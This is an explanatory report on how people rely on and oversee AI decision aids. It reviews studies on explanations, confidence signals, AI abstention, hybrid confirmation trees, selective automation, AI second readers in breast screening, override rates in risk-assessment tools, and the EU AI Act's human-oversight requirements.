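Early results were discouraging for designers who hoped that showing people an AI's reasons would help them notice when the reasons were bad. In the respiratory-failure study described earlier (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), a biased AI misled clinicians even though it explained its advice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether they were right or wrong.

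Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared written reasoning with highlighting. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 supplied a verdict, which was right in 80 percent of the cases. Averaging the two groups, people gave the wrong answer to the cases that the AI got wrong this often:

| What people saw | Wrong answers when the AI was wrong | Time per case |
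|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 7 seconds |
| Verdict only | 71% | 6 seconds |
| Verdict and highlighted text | 72% | 12 seconds |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 77% | 11 seconds |

Written reasoning made people accept more of the AI's verdicts, both right and wrong, while highlighting had no significant effect on overreliance. Both nearly doubled the time people took, but neither significantly changed overall accuracy.

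A radiology experiment had a more positive result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and a scan. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

| Format | AI's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis |
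|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where the AI's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.)

The last column shows that radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians to identify and correct the AI's errors. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It got one more case out of 20 right than in the first format, which could account for as much as 5 points of the 7.2-point difference between those two groups.

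Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all formats or wrong in all of them. But it still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for whether the AI was right, so the format itself may have some benefit.

Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses followed wrong advice most often, although the list was meant to make them consider other possibilities. GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format, so the cases may explain some of that difference.

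A wrong explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), an experiment with 160 people, such explanations worsened people's performance with the AI, and afterwards they understood less well how to do the task.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) theorize that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain from it. An explanation can therefore reduce overreliance if it makes the answer easier to verify than to work out from scratch.

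Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI suggested the exit to a maze, and people saw either no explanation or one of several kinds. Turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance, however hard the maze was. Following them takes about as much work as solving the maze. Other explanations drew the AI's route on the maze. In the simplest version, the line changed from red to blue where it went through a wall, so people could see at once that the answer was wrong.

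If an AI tells a benefits official that a claim arrived too late and points to the date stamp on page 30, the official can verify this in seconds without reading the whole file. But if an AI rates an inmate as high-risk and cites his age and past offences, the explanation makes the rating more persuasive without making it easier to check. An official who confirms both facts is no closer to knowing whether the inmate will reoffend.

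Kim and colleagues' results fit this theory. People relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it provided sources, which they could look up, or when its explanation was inconsistent, which they could spot without knowing the answer.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper by de Jong and colleagues, tested whether people would think harder if they saw only part of an explanation. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions.

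Making advice easy to check isn't always enough to prevent errors. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. Comparing that list with the photograph would have revealed the missing ingredient, but people who saw the explanation immediately were right only 8 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. A pointer to the evidence also doesn't show what the AI left out, so an official who checks the date stamp on page 30 may never see the letter on page 35 that extends the deadline.

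An AI can also describe what it has found without recommending a decision. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help for someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of AI only flagged features of the situation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

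But if people can ignore a biased flag more easily than a biased recommendation, they can probably ignore a helpful flag more easily too.

### Signals of how far to trust an answer

A confidence signal is meant to show people which answers to check. In one version of Buçinca and colleagues' meal task, the interface showed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever that confidence was low. People did no better with this version than with the explanation alone.

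A more elaborate signal had better results with physicians. After their 2025 trial of flawed ChatGPT recommendations, Qazi and colleagues ran a second one, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues:

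- ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give physicians a realistic idea of how often it is right.
- A rating of the recommendation for that particular case, shown as a number and as a traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases would have risen by about 15 points. The published summary doesn't report results separately for flawed and sound cases, so the cues might also have changed how physicians used correct advice.

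Everyone in the second group saw both cues, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light is the more likely source of the gain, because only it varies from case to case. The benchmark figure is always the same, so it can make physicians more or less willing to follow ChatGPT overall but can't help them decide in which cases to follow it. A high figure might even backfire, as the stated 96 percent may have done with the heart recordings.

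The light works only if the other models detect ChatGPT's errors. The trial was an easy test of this because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. But they may share ChatGPT's real errors, since companies train their models on much of the same text.

Suppose ChatGPT is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and the light is always green when ChatGPT is right. If the other models catch 90 of the errors, physicians will see a green light on only 10 wrong answers. If the other models share 60 of the errors, physicians will see a green light on 60 wrong answers. ChatGPT would still be right in 94 percent of the cases with a green light, but physicians would have a new reason not to check the 60 errors that only they could still catch.

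A fairer trial would use errors the AI made on its own. It would also need one group with only the light and another with only the benchmark figure.

### Advisers that decline to answer

An AI can withhold a doubtful answer instead of marking it as doubtful. Suppose an AI would get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and it declines to answer 150, including 60 of those 100. It then gives 850 answers, of which 40 are wrong, so its error rate falls from 10 percent to 4.7 percent. People have to decide the other 150 cases alone, and those may be hard for them too.

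Whether this raises accuracy also depends on how people treat the advice they still receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, using a series of personal finance decisions. One group received advice on every decision. Another group received advice on only some decisions and knew the AI was designed that way. The researchers chose at random which decisions would get no advice, and the advice was equally good in both groups.

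People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the AI's advice when it sometimes declined to advise. When it advised every time, they accepted less as the task went on. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the strain of repeatedly comparing the AI's view with their own, which was relieved when the AI gave no advice. People who did not consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less advice when the AI sometimes declined.

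This experiment used only sound advice, so it can't show whether people also become more likely to accept wrong advice. That is a risk, because an AI that sometimes answers "I don't know" may seem especially trustworthy when it does give advice. But people who underrate good advice could benefit, and an exploratory analysis suggested that the self-described experts became more accurate.

The AI also has to make clear when it is declining to give a rating. In Skitka's flight simulation, students missed events because they assumed nothing was wrong when the automated aid gave no alert. A blank space next to an inmate's name could mislead an official in the same way, whereas "no rating: please assess this file yourself" would prompt the official to look.

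### Advice from several AIs

Showing people answers from several AIs could reveal doubtful cases without any special signal, because they would see the AIs disagree. *More Isn't Always Better* tested this with 348 people, who predicted incomes, reoffending and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70 percent of the time.

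People were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further improvement. Overreliance was greatest when the AIs largely agreed. A single dissenting AI made people less inclined to follow the majority, while wide disagreement confused them and made them worse at deciding which advice to use.

Following AIs that agree can be sensible. If three AIs are each right 70 percent of the time on a two-way question and their errors are independent, they will all agree in 37 percent of cases and be right in 93 percent of those. If they always make the same errors, they will agree every time but be right only 70 percent of the time. When the AIs agree, people see the same thing on the screen in both situations, so they can't tell from the agreement alone how likely the AIs are to be right. The AIs in this experiment were probably somewhere in between, because the researchers had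 picked them to give varied predictions but had trained them all on the same 500 records for each task.

An institution could check the AIs' answers against the known outcomes of past cases and tell officials how often the AIs are right when they agree. Officials would still have to decide what to do when the AIs differ. The paper cites earlier research in which people who weighed several opinions for themselves were usually less accurate than a simple average or majority vote.

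## Combining judgements made independently

Agreement between a person and an AI, like agreement between AIs, is weaker evidence that an answer is right when they share errors. Showing the person the AI's answer makes shared errors more likely.

Suppose an official and an AI each give a file one of two possible ratings, and their errors are independent. If the official is right on 70 percent of files and the AI on 80 percent, they will agree on 62 percent, and 90 percent of those shared ratings will be right. Now suppose the official sees the AI's rating first and goes along with it on nine files out of ten, whether or not it is right. They will agree more often, but only 80 percent of their shared ratings will be right, the same as for the AI alone, so the official's agreement adds no information.

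Radiologists in a Swedish study made errors more like an AI's once they could see its output. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer, first without an AI and then, after a six-week break, with it. The AI alone caught 69 percent of the cancers and correctly cleared 96 percent of the healthy women. With its help, the radiologists caught fewer cancers (75 percent, down from 81) and cleared more healthy women (86 percent, up from 67). With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed. The reading with AI always came second, so practice may explain part of the change.

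### The hybrid confirmation tree

In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person, judging alone, decides if they disagree.

If people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy on a two-way decision is:

ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the AI is wrong, and the third covers cases where only the first person is wrong.

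If each person is right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, the terms are 0.56, 0.098 and 0.168, so the tree is right 82.6 percent of the time. Its accuracy is 91 percent when the AI is right, because it is then wrong only if both people are wrong, and 49 percent when the AI is wrong, because both people must then be right. The tree uses the second person in 38 percent of cases.

In this example, the tree is 21 percentage points more accurate than one person working alone when the AI is right, and 21 points less accurate when the AI is wrong. Under these assumptions the gain and the loss are always equal, so the tree is more accurate than a single person whenever the AI is right more than half of the time. If people are right 70 percent of the time, the tree is more accurate than the AI alone only when the AI is right less than about 84 percent of the time. With an AI that is right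 95 percent of the time, the tree is right only 89 percent of the time.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, geopolitical forecasts and rearrest. The rule was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgements, but the AI alone was more accurate than the rule in all six datasets. People and the AI made the same choices more often than their accuracy alone would explain, so combining their judgements could correct fewer errors.

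The tree also lets an institution choose which errors to avoid, because many AIs give a probability and the institution sets the cut-off. With the cut-off at one extreme, the AI counts every inmate as high-risk, and an inmate gets a low rating only if both officials choose it. At the other extreme, the AI counts every inmate as low-risk, so both officials must choose a high rating for an inmate to get one. Berger and colleagues found that cut-offs in between gave a range of trade-offs that aren't possible with a majority vote.

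### The tree against ordinary AI advice

*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice before deciding. The researchers used ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake hotel reviews. They paired up people who had judged the same cases without AI and calculated what the tree would have decided.

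The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95 percent interval 3.7 to 5.3), although the intervals for four individual datasets included zero. The tree needed a second person in 20 percent of cases when experts judged growths in colonoscopy videos, and in 49 percent when people judged hotel reviews.

Its advantage came entirely from the cases that the AI got right:

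| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tree's accuracy compared with advised people | +10.4 points | −11.9 points |
| Tree's accuracy compared with unaided people | +15.9 points | −17.2 points |
| Advised people who disagreed with the AI and then adopted its answer | 34% | 20% |
| Second person in the tree backed the AI | 71% | 53% |

People who disagreed with correct advice from the AI usually kept their own wrong answer. An independent second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI about twice as often.

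When the AI was wrong, though, the tree did about 12 points worse than advised people and 17 points worse than people with no AI. Hiding the AI's answer keeps it from influencing each person's judgement, but the answer still counts towards the result. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody looks at the case again. If the first person is right, the second can still be wrong. In these datasets the second person was wrong slightly more than half of the time, so the cases the AI got wrong were evidently hard for people too.

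The AI was right 77 percent of the time across the datasets, so the gains outweighed the losses. At the rates in the table, the tree beats ordinary advice if the AI is right more than about 53 percent of the time.

This was a reanalysis of studies in which nobody took part in a tree. In a real office, the second person would know that every case they received was in dispute, and the first might take less care knowing that the AI was also judging the file. The comparison also favours the tree because it uses up to 50% more human labour. In a two-way decision, someone who disagrees with correct advice has already got the case wrong, whereas the second person starts afresh. Some of the gain may therefore come from adding a person rather than from hiding the AI's answer. Giving the disputed cases to a second person who had also seen the advice would help to separate these two effects, but the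 researchers did not test that.

The tree's advantage over AI advice depends on how accurate the second person is. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI, the researchers sorted them into three groups by unaided accuracy. When the second person came from the top group, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for the weakest people and 5.6 for the strongest. It did 1 to 3 points worse than advice when the second person came from the bottom group. An institution could therefore save its best people for disputed cases.

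Even when the AI's advice came with explanations, people who received it were usually less accurate than the tree. The tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two, and less accurate in three. Those three all involved hotel reviews, which people alone judged correctly only 51 percent of the time. A tie-breaker who is nearly guessing adds little, and people did better there by following an AI that was right 87 percent of the time.

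### Following too little, or following the wrong advice

The signal detection model in *Beyond AI advice* can show how much of the shortfall comes from following advice too rarely and how much from following the wrong advice. Let H be how often people adopt right advice that they initially disagreed with, and F how often they adopt wrong advice that they initially disagreed with. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

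c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50 percent at zero. The first number, d′, measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and is zero if they can't do it at all. The second, c, measures their general leaning, and is positive if they tend to reject advice. An advised person's accuracy is:

ha + h(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − h)aH

The pooled rates of 34 and 20 percent give a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.63, which means they were inclined to reject both. In the earlier example, where people are right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, someone with the pooled rates would be right 75.4 percent of the time, about 7 points below the tree.

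If this person followed the AI as often as was ideal for their current skill at spotting bad advice, they would adopt 93 percent of the right advice and 85 percent of the wrong advice, and would be right 80.4 percent of the time. Following the AI too rarely would therefore account for 5 of the 7 points, and poor skill at spotting bad advice for the rest.

The second person in the tree backed the AI 71 percent of the time when it was right and 53 percent when it was wrong. The same calculation gives a d′ of about 0.48, barely higher than for advised people. On these figures, the tree did better mostly because the second person backed the AI more often. An institution with an accurate AI might get a similar gain without a second person if it could persuade people to accept more advice, though they would also accept more of the AI's errors. This comparison is only a rough guide, because averages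 over ten different tasks can hide differences within each.

In 37 of 41 comparisons, the model correctly predicted whether the tree or advice would do better. It predicts that advice can do better when the AI is much more accurate than people and people readily follow it, or when people are unusually good at spotting its mistakes.

### Leaving only the uncertain cases to people

The tree sends every case to at least one person. An institution could instead let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and leave the others to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) develops a method for choosing which cases to automate and tests it on fact-checking.

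The method needs an AI whose stated probabilities are accurate, so that 90 percent of the statements it rates as 90 percent likely to be true are true. Let x be the probability the AI states, and let V(x) be how often people are right when they see it. If the AI decides a case alone, its accuracy is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If x is 90 percent and V(x) is only 80 percent, having people decide instead of the AI lowers accuracy by 10 points.

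To estimate V, the researchers paid 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each, drawn from Wikipedia. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and could search the web. They did worse than GPT-4o alone when its estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent. When its estimate was 50 percent, they were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for GPT-4o.

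In a second experiment, new participants judged statements under five policies. The table adds full automation for comparison.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with one of three broad probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
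| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

The best policy left about 45 percent of statements to people. Showing them the AI's probability on those statements raised overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. An institution that automated the confident cases could therefore hide the AI's probability on the rest and lose almost no accuracy, at least on this task. If the law or public opinion requires a person to decide every case, showing the probability is well worth doing, and three broad levels work about as well as an exact figure.

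People were less accurate than the AI on cases where it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. In the first experiment, 29 percent of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's underuse of the AI's probability would raise it by only 0.1. Participants also spent about 40 percent less time on statements that the AI confidently rated true than on those it rated equally likely to be true or false.

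The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on which other cases the AI has automated, which isn't quite true. People working without the AI's probability did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for them. The predictions for the other policies were off by no more than that.

People can improve accuracy less when the AI is more accurate. The researchers used their estimate of V to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search but no human help, the model judged 86.4 percent of statements correctly. The best policy would leave 13.9 percent of statements to people and raise accuracy to 86.7 percent. Having people decide every statement with the model's help would lower accuracy to 83.0 percent. No participants worked with the new model, so both predictions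 assume that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

One weakness of selective automation is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. If the AI gives each of 1,000 decisions a 95 percent chance of being right, and those probabilities are accurate, about 50 of the decisions will be wrong. An institution also has to keep checking the AI's probabilities against real outcomes, because the AI could become overconfident if the kinds of cases change.

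### AI as the second reader of mammograms

Breast screening has used a human version of the confirmation tree for years. In many countries, two readers separately examine each mammogram, and an arbitration panel settles disagreements. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the second reader may or may not know the first reader's decision. An AI can replace the second reader without changing the rest of the process.

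Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They combined the first reader's original decision with a Google AI's and compared the result with that of the two original readers. In both versions, pairs of readers then arbitrated the cases that needed it under each centre's rules.

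With AI as the second reader, screening caught 49.2 percent of cancers and correctly cleared 96.8 percent of healthy women, compared with 48.0 and 96.5 percent with two human readers. The share of cancers caught looks low because the total includes cancers found up to 39 months later, many of which nobody could have seen at the time. The researchers concluded that AI was no worse than a human second reader. Replacing the second reader halved the initial readings done by people but increased arbitrations by 53 percent. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time falls by about 40 percent.

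Arbitration removed much of the AI's potential benefit. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 32 percent of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, about twice as many as two human readers had flagged. After arbitration, the share was 9 percent with the AI and 6 percent with two human readers. The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbiters had some reason to disagree. They also correctly overruled it on 2,307 healthy women.

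Unlike the second person in the tree, these arbiters could see both the AI's marks and the first reader's opinion. If they had judged more independently, they might have caught some of the 93 cancers, but readers who see no marks may miss faint signs that the AI found. The study can't show which effect is larger.

Another British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), kept the AI's result hidden until readers had made their normal decision. It followed 10,889 women at a Scottish screening service. Readers examined each mammogram as usual, including any arbitration, and then saw the AI's result only if it suggested recalling a woman they had decided not to recall. This happened 1,345 times. After another look, which usually took less than 30 seconds, they recalled 55 of these women and found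 11 cancers beyond the 106 that normal screening had found.

In this design, the AI could reopen a decision not to recall but could not cancel a recall. If the AI missed a cancer, the woman was no worse off than she would have been without it. Its false alarms took up some reading time and led to 44 recalls of women in whom doctors found no cancer.

The extra readings increased the workload by 6 percent. To test a way of reducing it, de Vries and colleagues simulated using the AI as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a woman didn't need to return. Combined with the extra check, this would have cut human readings by up to 31 percent and still found the 11 extra cancers. But no second person would have checked for cancers that both the first reader and the AI had missed. In the simulation, none of the cancers found by normal screening were missed, though the researchers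 don't yet know how many others will appear before the women's next screening.

Results from live use elsewhere are also positive. De Vries and colleagues report that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, one radiologist and an AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, with 4 percent fewer recalls. In Denmark, AI-assisted reading found one more cancer per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by a third. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment for EDITH, a British trial of AI in breast screening, but warns that the technology won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

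### Comparing the designs

These studies used different tasks and different AIs, so their results don't show which design is best. A made-up example lets us compare the designs under the same assumptions. Suppose again that people are right 70 percent of the time, the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. For selective automation, suppose also that the AI is confident about half of the cases and gets 95 percent of those right. It would get only 65 percent of the rest right, so people decide those alone.

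| Design | Overall accuracy | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Human judgements per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 1 |
| One person with AI advice (34% and 20% adoption) | 75.4% | 80.2% | 56.0% | 1 |
| Majority of three people | 78.4% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 2.42 |
| AI alone | 80.0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Selective automation | 82.5% | 87.8% | 61.3% | 0.5 |
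| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 91.0% | 49.0% | 1.38 |

(The majority vote consults a third person only when the first two disagree.)

The tree and selective automation are almost equally accurate here, but selective automation uses much less labour and handles the AI's errors better. This result depends on the AI reliably flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong, and on people being as accurate on those cases as on others. If people were right on only 60 percent of the flagged cases, selective automation's accuracy would fall to 77.5 percent, below that of the AI alone. The majority vote is safest when the AI is wrong because it doesn't use the AI, but it needs the most people.

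An institution that wants to avoid one type of error more than the other could copy the Scottish design. In a benefits office, for example, one official could decide each claim without the AI, and a second could assess afresh any claim that the first refused but the AI would have granted. At the accuracy levels above, the office would grant 87 percent of valid claims, up from 70 percent with one official, and 34 percent of invalid claims, up from 30. A wrong AI answer could lead to an invalid payment or waste an official's time, but it could not turn an approval into a refusal.

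## Human sign-off in deployed systems and in law

Researchers who plant wrong advice know exactly when a person should have rejected it. Institutions rarely know this about their own systems, because their records may show how often officials changed the AI's answer but usually not whether the change was right.

### What a low override rate can show

Officials disagreed with RisCanvi, the risk-assessment tool used in Catalan prisons, only 3.2 percent of the time, according to a 2021 report that Agudo and colleagues cite. Yet only about 18 percent of the inmates the tool rated high-risk reoffended. Officials therefore seem to have approved bad predictions without checking them.

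The process is less automatic than those figures suggest. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* describes how staff interview each inmate at least every six months and enter their findings into a program, which calculates the risk with a fixed statistical formula. About 100 "validators" then decide whether the rating fits. A Catalan official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators agree with the rating in at least 95 percent of cases. They may agree partly because the rating depends on what staff have already concluded about the inmate.

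RisCanvi's flags are informative even though only 18 percent of flagged inmates reoffend. In a 2014 evaluation, the tool flagged 77 percent of the inmates who reoffended and gave a low rating to 57 percent of those who didn't. If 110 of 1,000 inmates reoffend, then at those rates the tool flags 85 of them and 383 of the other 890. So 18 percent of flagged inmates reoffend, compared with under 5 percent of the rest. An official who overrode every flag would be right 82 percent of the time but would miss most of the people who reoffend.

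Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi, found that the tool's short screening version identified none of the inmates who went on to break the terms of their sentence. Because such breaches followed only 0.58 percent of assessments, an official who confirmed every low rating would still almost always be right, while missing every breach.

To detect automation bias, an institution needs to know which ratings officials changed. In this made-up example, two offices each handle 1,000 files with two possible ratings, and both have an override rate of 3.2 percent:

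| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI ratings | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong ratings that officials corrected | 28 | 6 |
| Right ratings that officials changed | 4 | 26 |
| Total overrides | 32 | 32 |
| Errors left | 16 | 220 |

Officials in Office A catch most of the AI's errors. Those in Office B might as well be choosing files at random.

The limited evidence on which office Catalonia resembles is mixed. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts, so agreeing with it need not make decisions worse. He also finds that it tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If officials would often have chosen a higher rating without it, agreement of about 97 percent suggests that the tool changes some of their minds.

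Override rates also depend on what the rules allow. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack a woman who has reported him. Officers changed only about 5 percent of its ratings, according to a 2022 Eticas audit cited in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026). But officers may only raise a rating, and they have to write an extra report to do so. The 5 percent therefore excludes every case where an officer thought the rating was too high, and probably some where an officer thought it was too low but didn't have time for the report.

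Override rates also leave out people with no current rating. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022 had no valid risk assessment at the time, so better review of the ratings would not have helped in those cases.

### Hotline workers who caught a computer's mistakes

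A computer fault in Pennsylvania made it possible to compare how officials responded to right and wrong scores in real cases. Workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk to the child. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" flag, and workers could decline to investigate them only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that the system had been miscalculating some scores, often because it recorded zeros for information the county had on file.

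*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have produced. Workers investigated 66 percent of the cases with a mandatory flag, so they overrode about a third of the flags even though overriding one required approval. They investigated 57 percent of the cases that were flagged by mistake.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have carried the mandatory flag, whatever score appeared on the screen. The investigations supported these choices. Among the investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than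 half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

The tool still influenced the workers. Before it arrived, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have qualified for a mandatory flag, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 percent, so they were choosing different cases rather than more of them.

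This is some of the best evidence that people can catch an AI's errors on the job, but the conditions were favourable. The workers could look up the correct records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well. The fault also produced scores that conflicted with information the workers could see. When a correctly calculated score is wrong about a family's future, the file may contain nothing that reveals the error. Because the errors were not randomly assigned, cases with wrong scores may also have differed from the others in ways that affected the workers' decisions.

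### What a banker's approval did for customers

Frequent disagreement doesn't show that people are correcting errors either. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 27 bankers at a German savings bank to advise on personal loans that customers could invest in. Each banker judged ten loans, first alone and then with an AI's estimate of the default risk. The bankers had the final say and earned money for accurate recommendations.

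On 30 percent of the loans, the bankers' final recommendations differed from those implied by the AI's estimates. The bankers were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. By these figures, they were right in about 45 percent of the disagreements, so they introduced roughly as many errors as they corrected. Their override rate was about nine times the one reported for RisCanvi.

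Customers followed advice more often when they thought a banker had been involved. Yang and colleagues gave 130 customers advice on ten loans and told them it came from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker. On the four loans where the AI alone and the banker with the AI gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched it 68 percent of the time when they thought it came from an AI alone and 79 percent when they thought a banker had worked with the AI. Customers followed the banker's advice about equally often whether or not they knew an AI had helped.

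A follow-up online experiment suggested that a banker's involvement made people feel more comfortable but didn't make them think the advice was more accurate. This reassurance helped customers because the advice was mostly good and following it earned them more money. If the advice had been bad, the reassurance would have cost them money. A human signature can therefore increase people's trust in a decision without improving the decision, which matters for laws that require a signature.

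### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include many in policing, justice, employment and public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, called automation bias in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

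None of this specifies when an institution should show the AI's answer. An official could be aware of automation bias and still see the rating first and never record an independent view. Vicente and Matute note more generally that current laws don't define adequate supervision or the skills it requires.

Awareness is also a weak safeguard. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still scored lower when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors, and the warnings that Vicente and Matute tested had mixed results. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act puts the duty to enable awareness on the company that provides the system, although the setting in which people use the system also contributes to automation bias. A provider can't, for example, give a benefits official more time per file. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. A regulator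 can check whether a warning exists much more easily than whether an official was aware of a bias while reading a particular file.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. Separate verification should stop one person from copying the other, but both can still be misled by the same AI match, since that match is what they are verifying.

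These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament updated in October 2026, the new date is 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, including those used in justice and public services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also weakened a general duty on training, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

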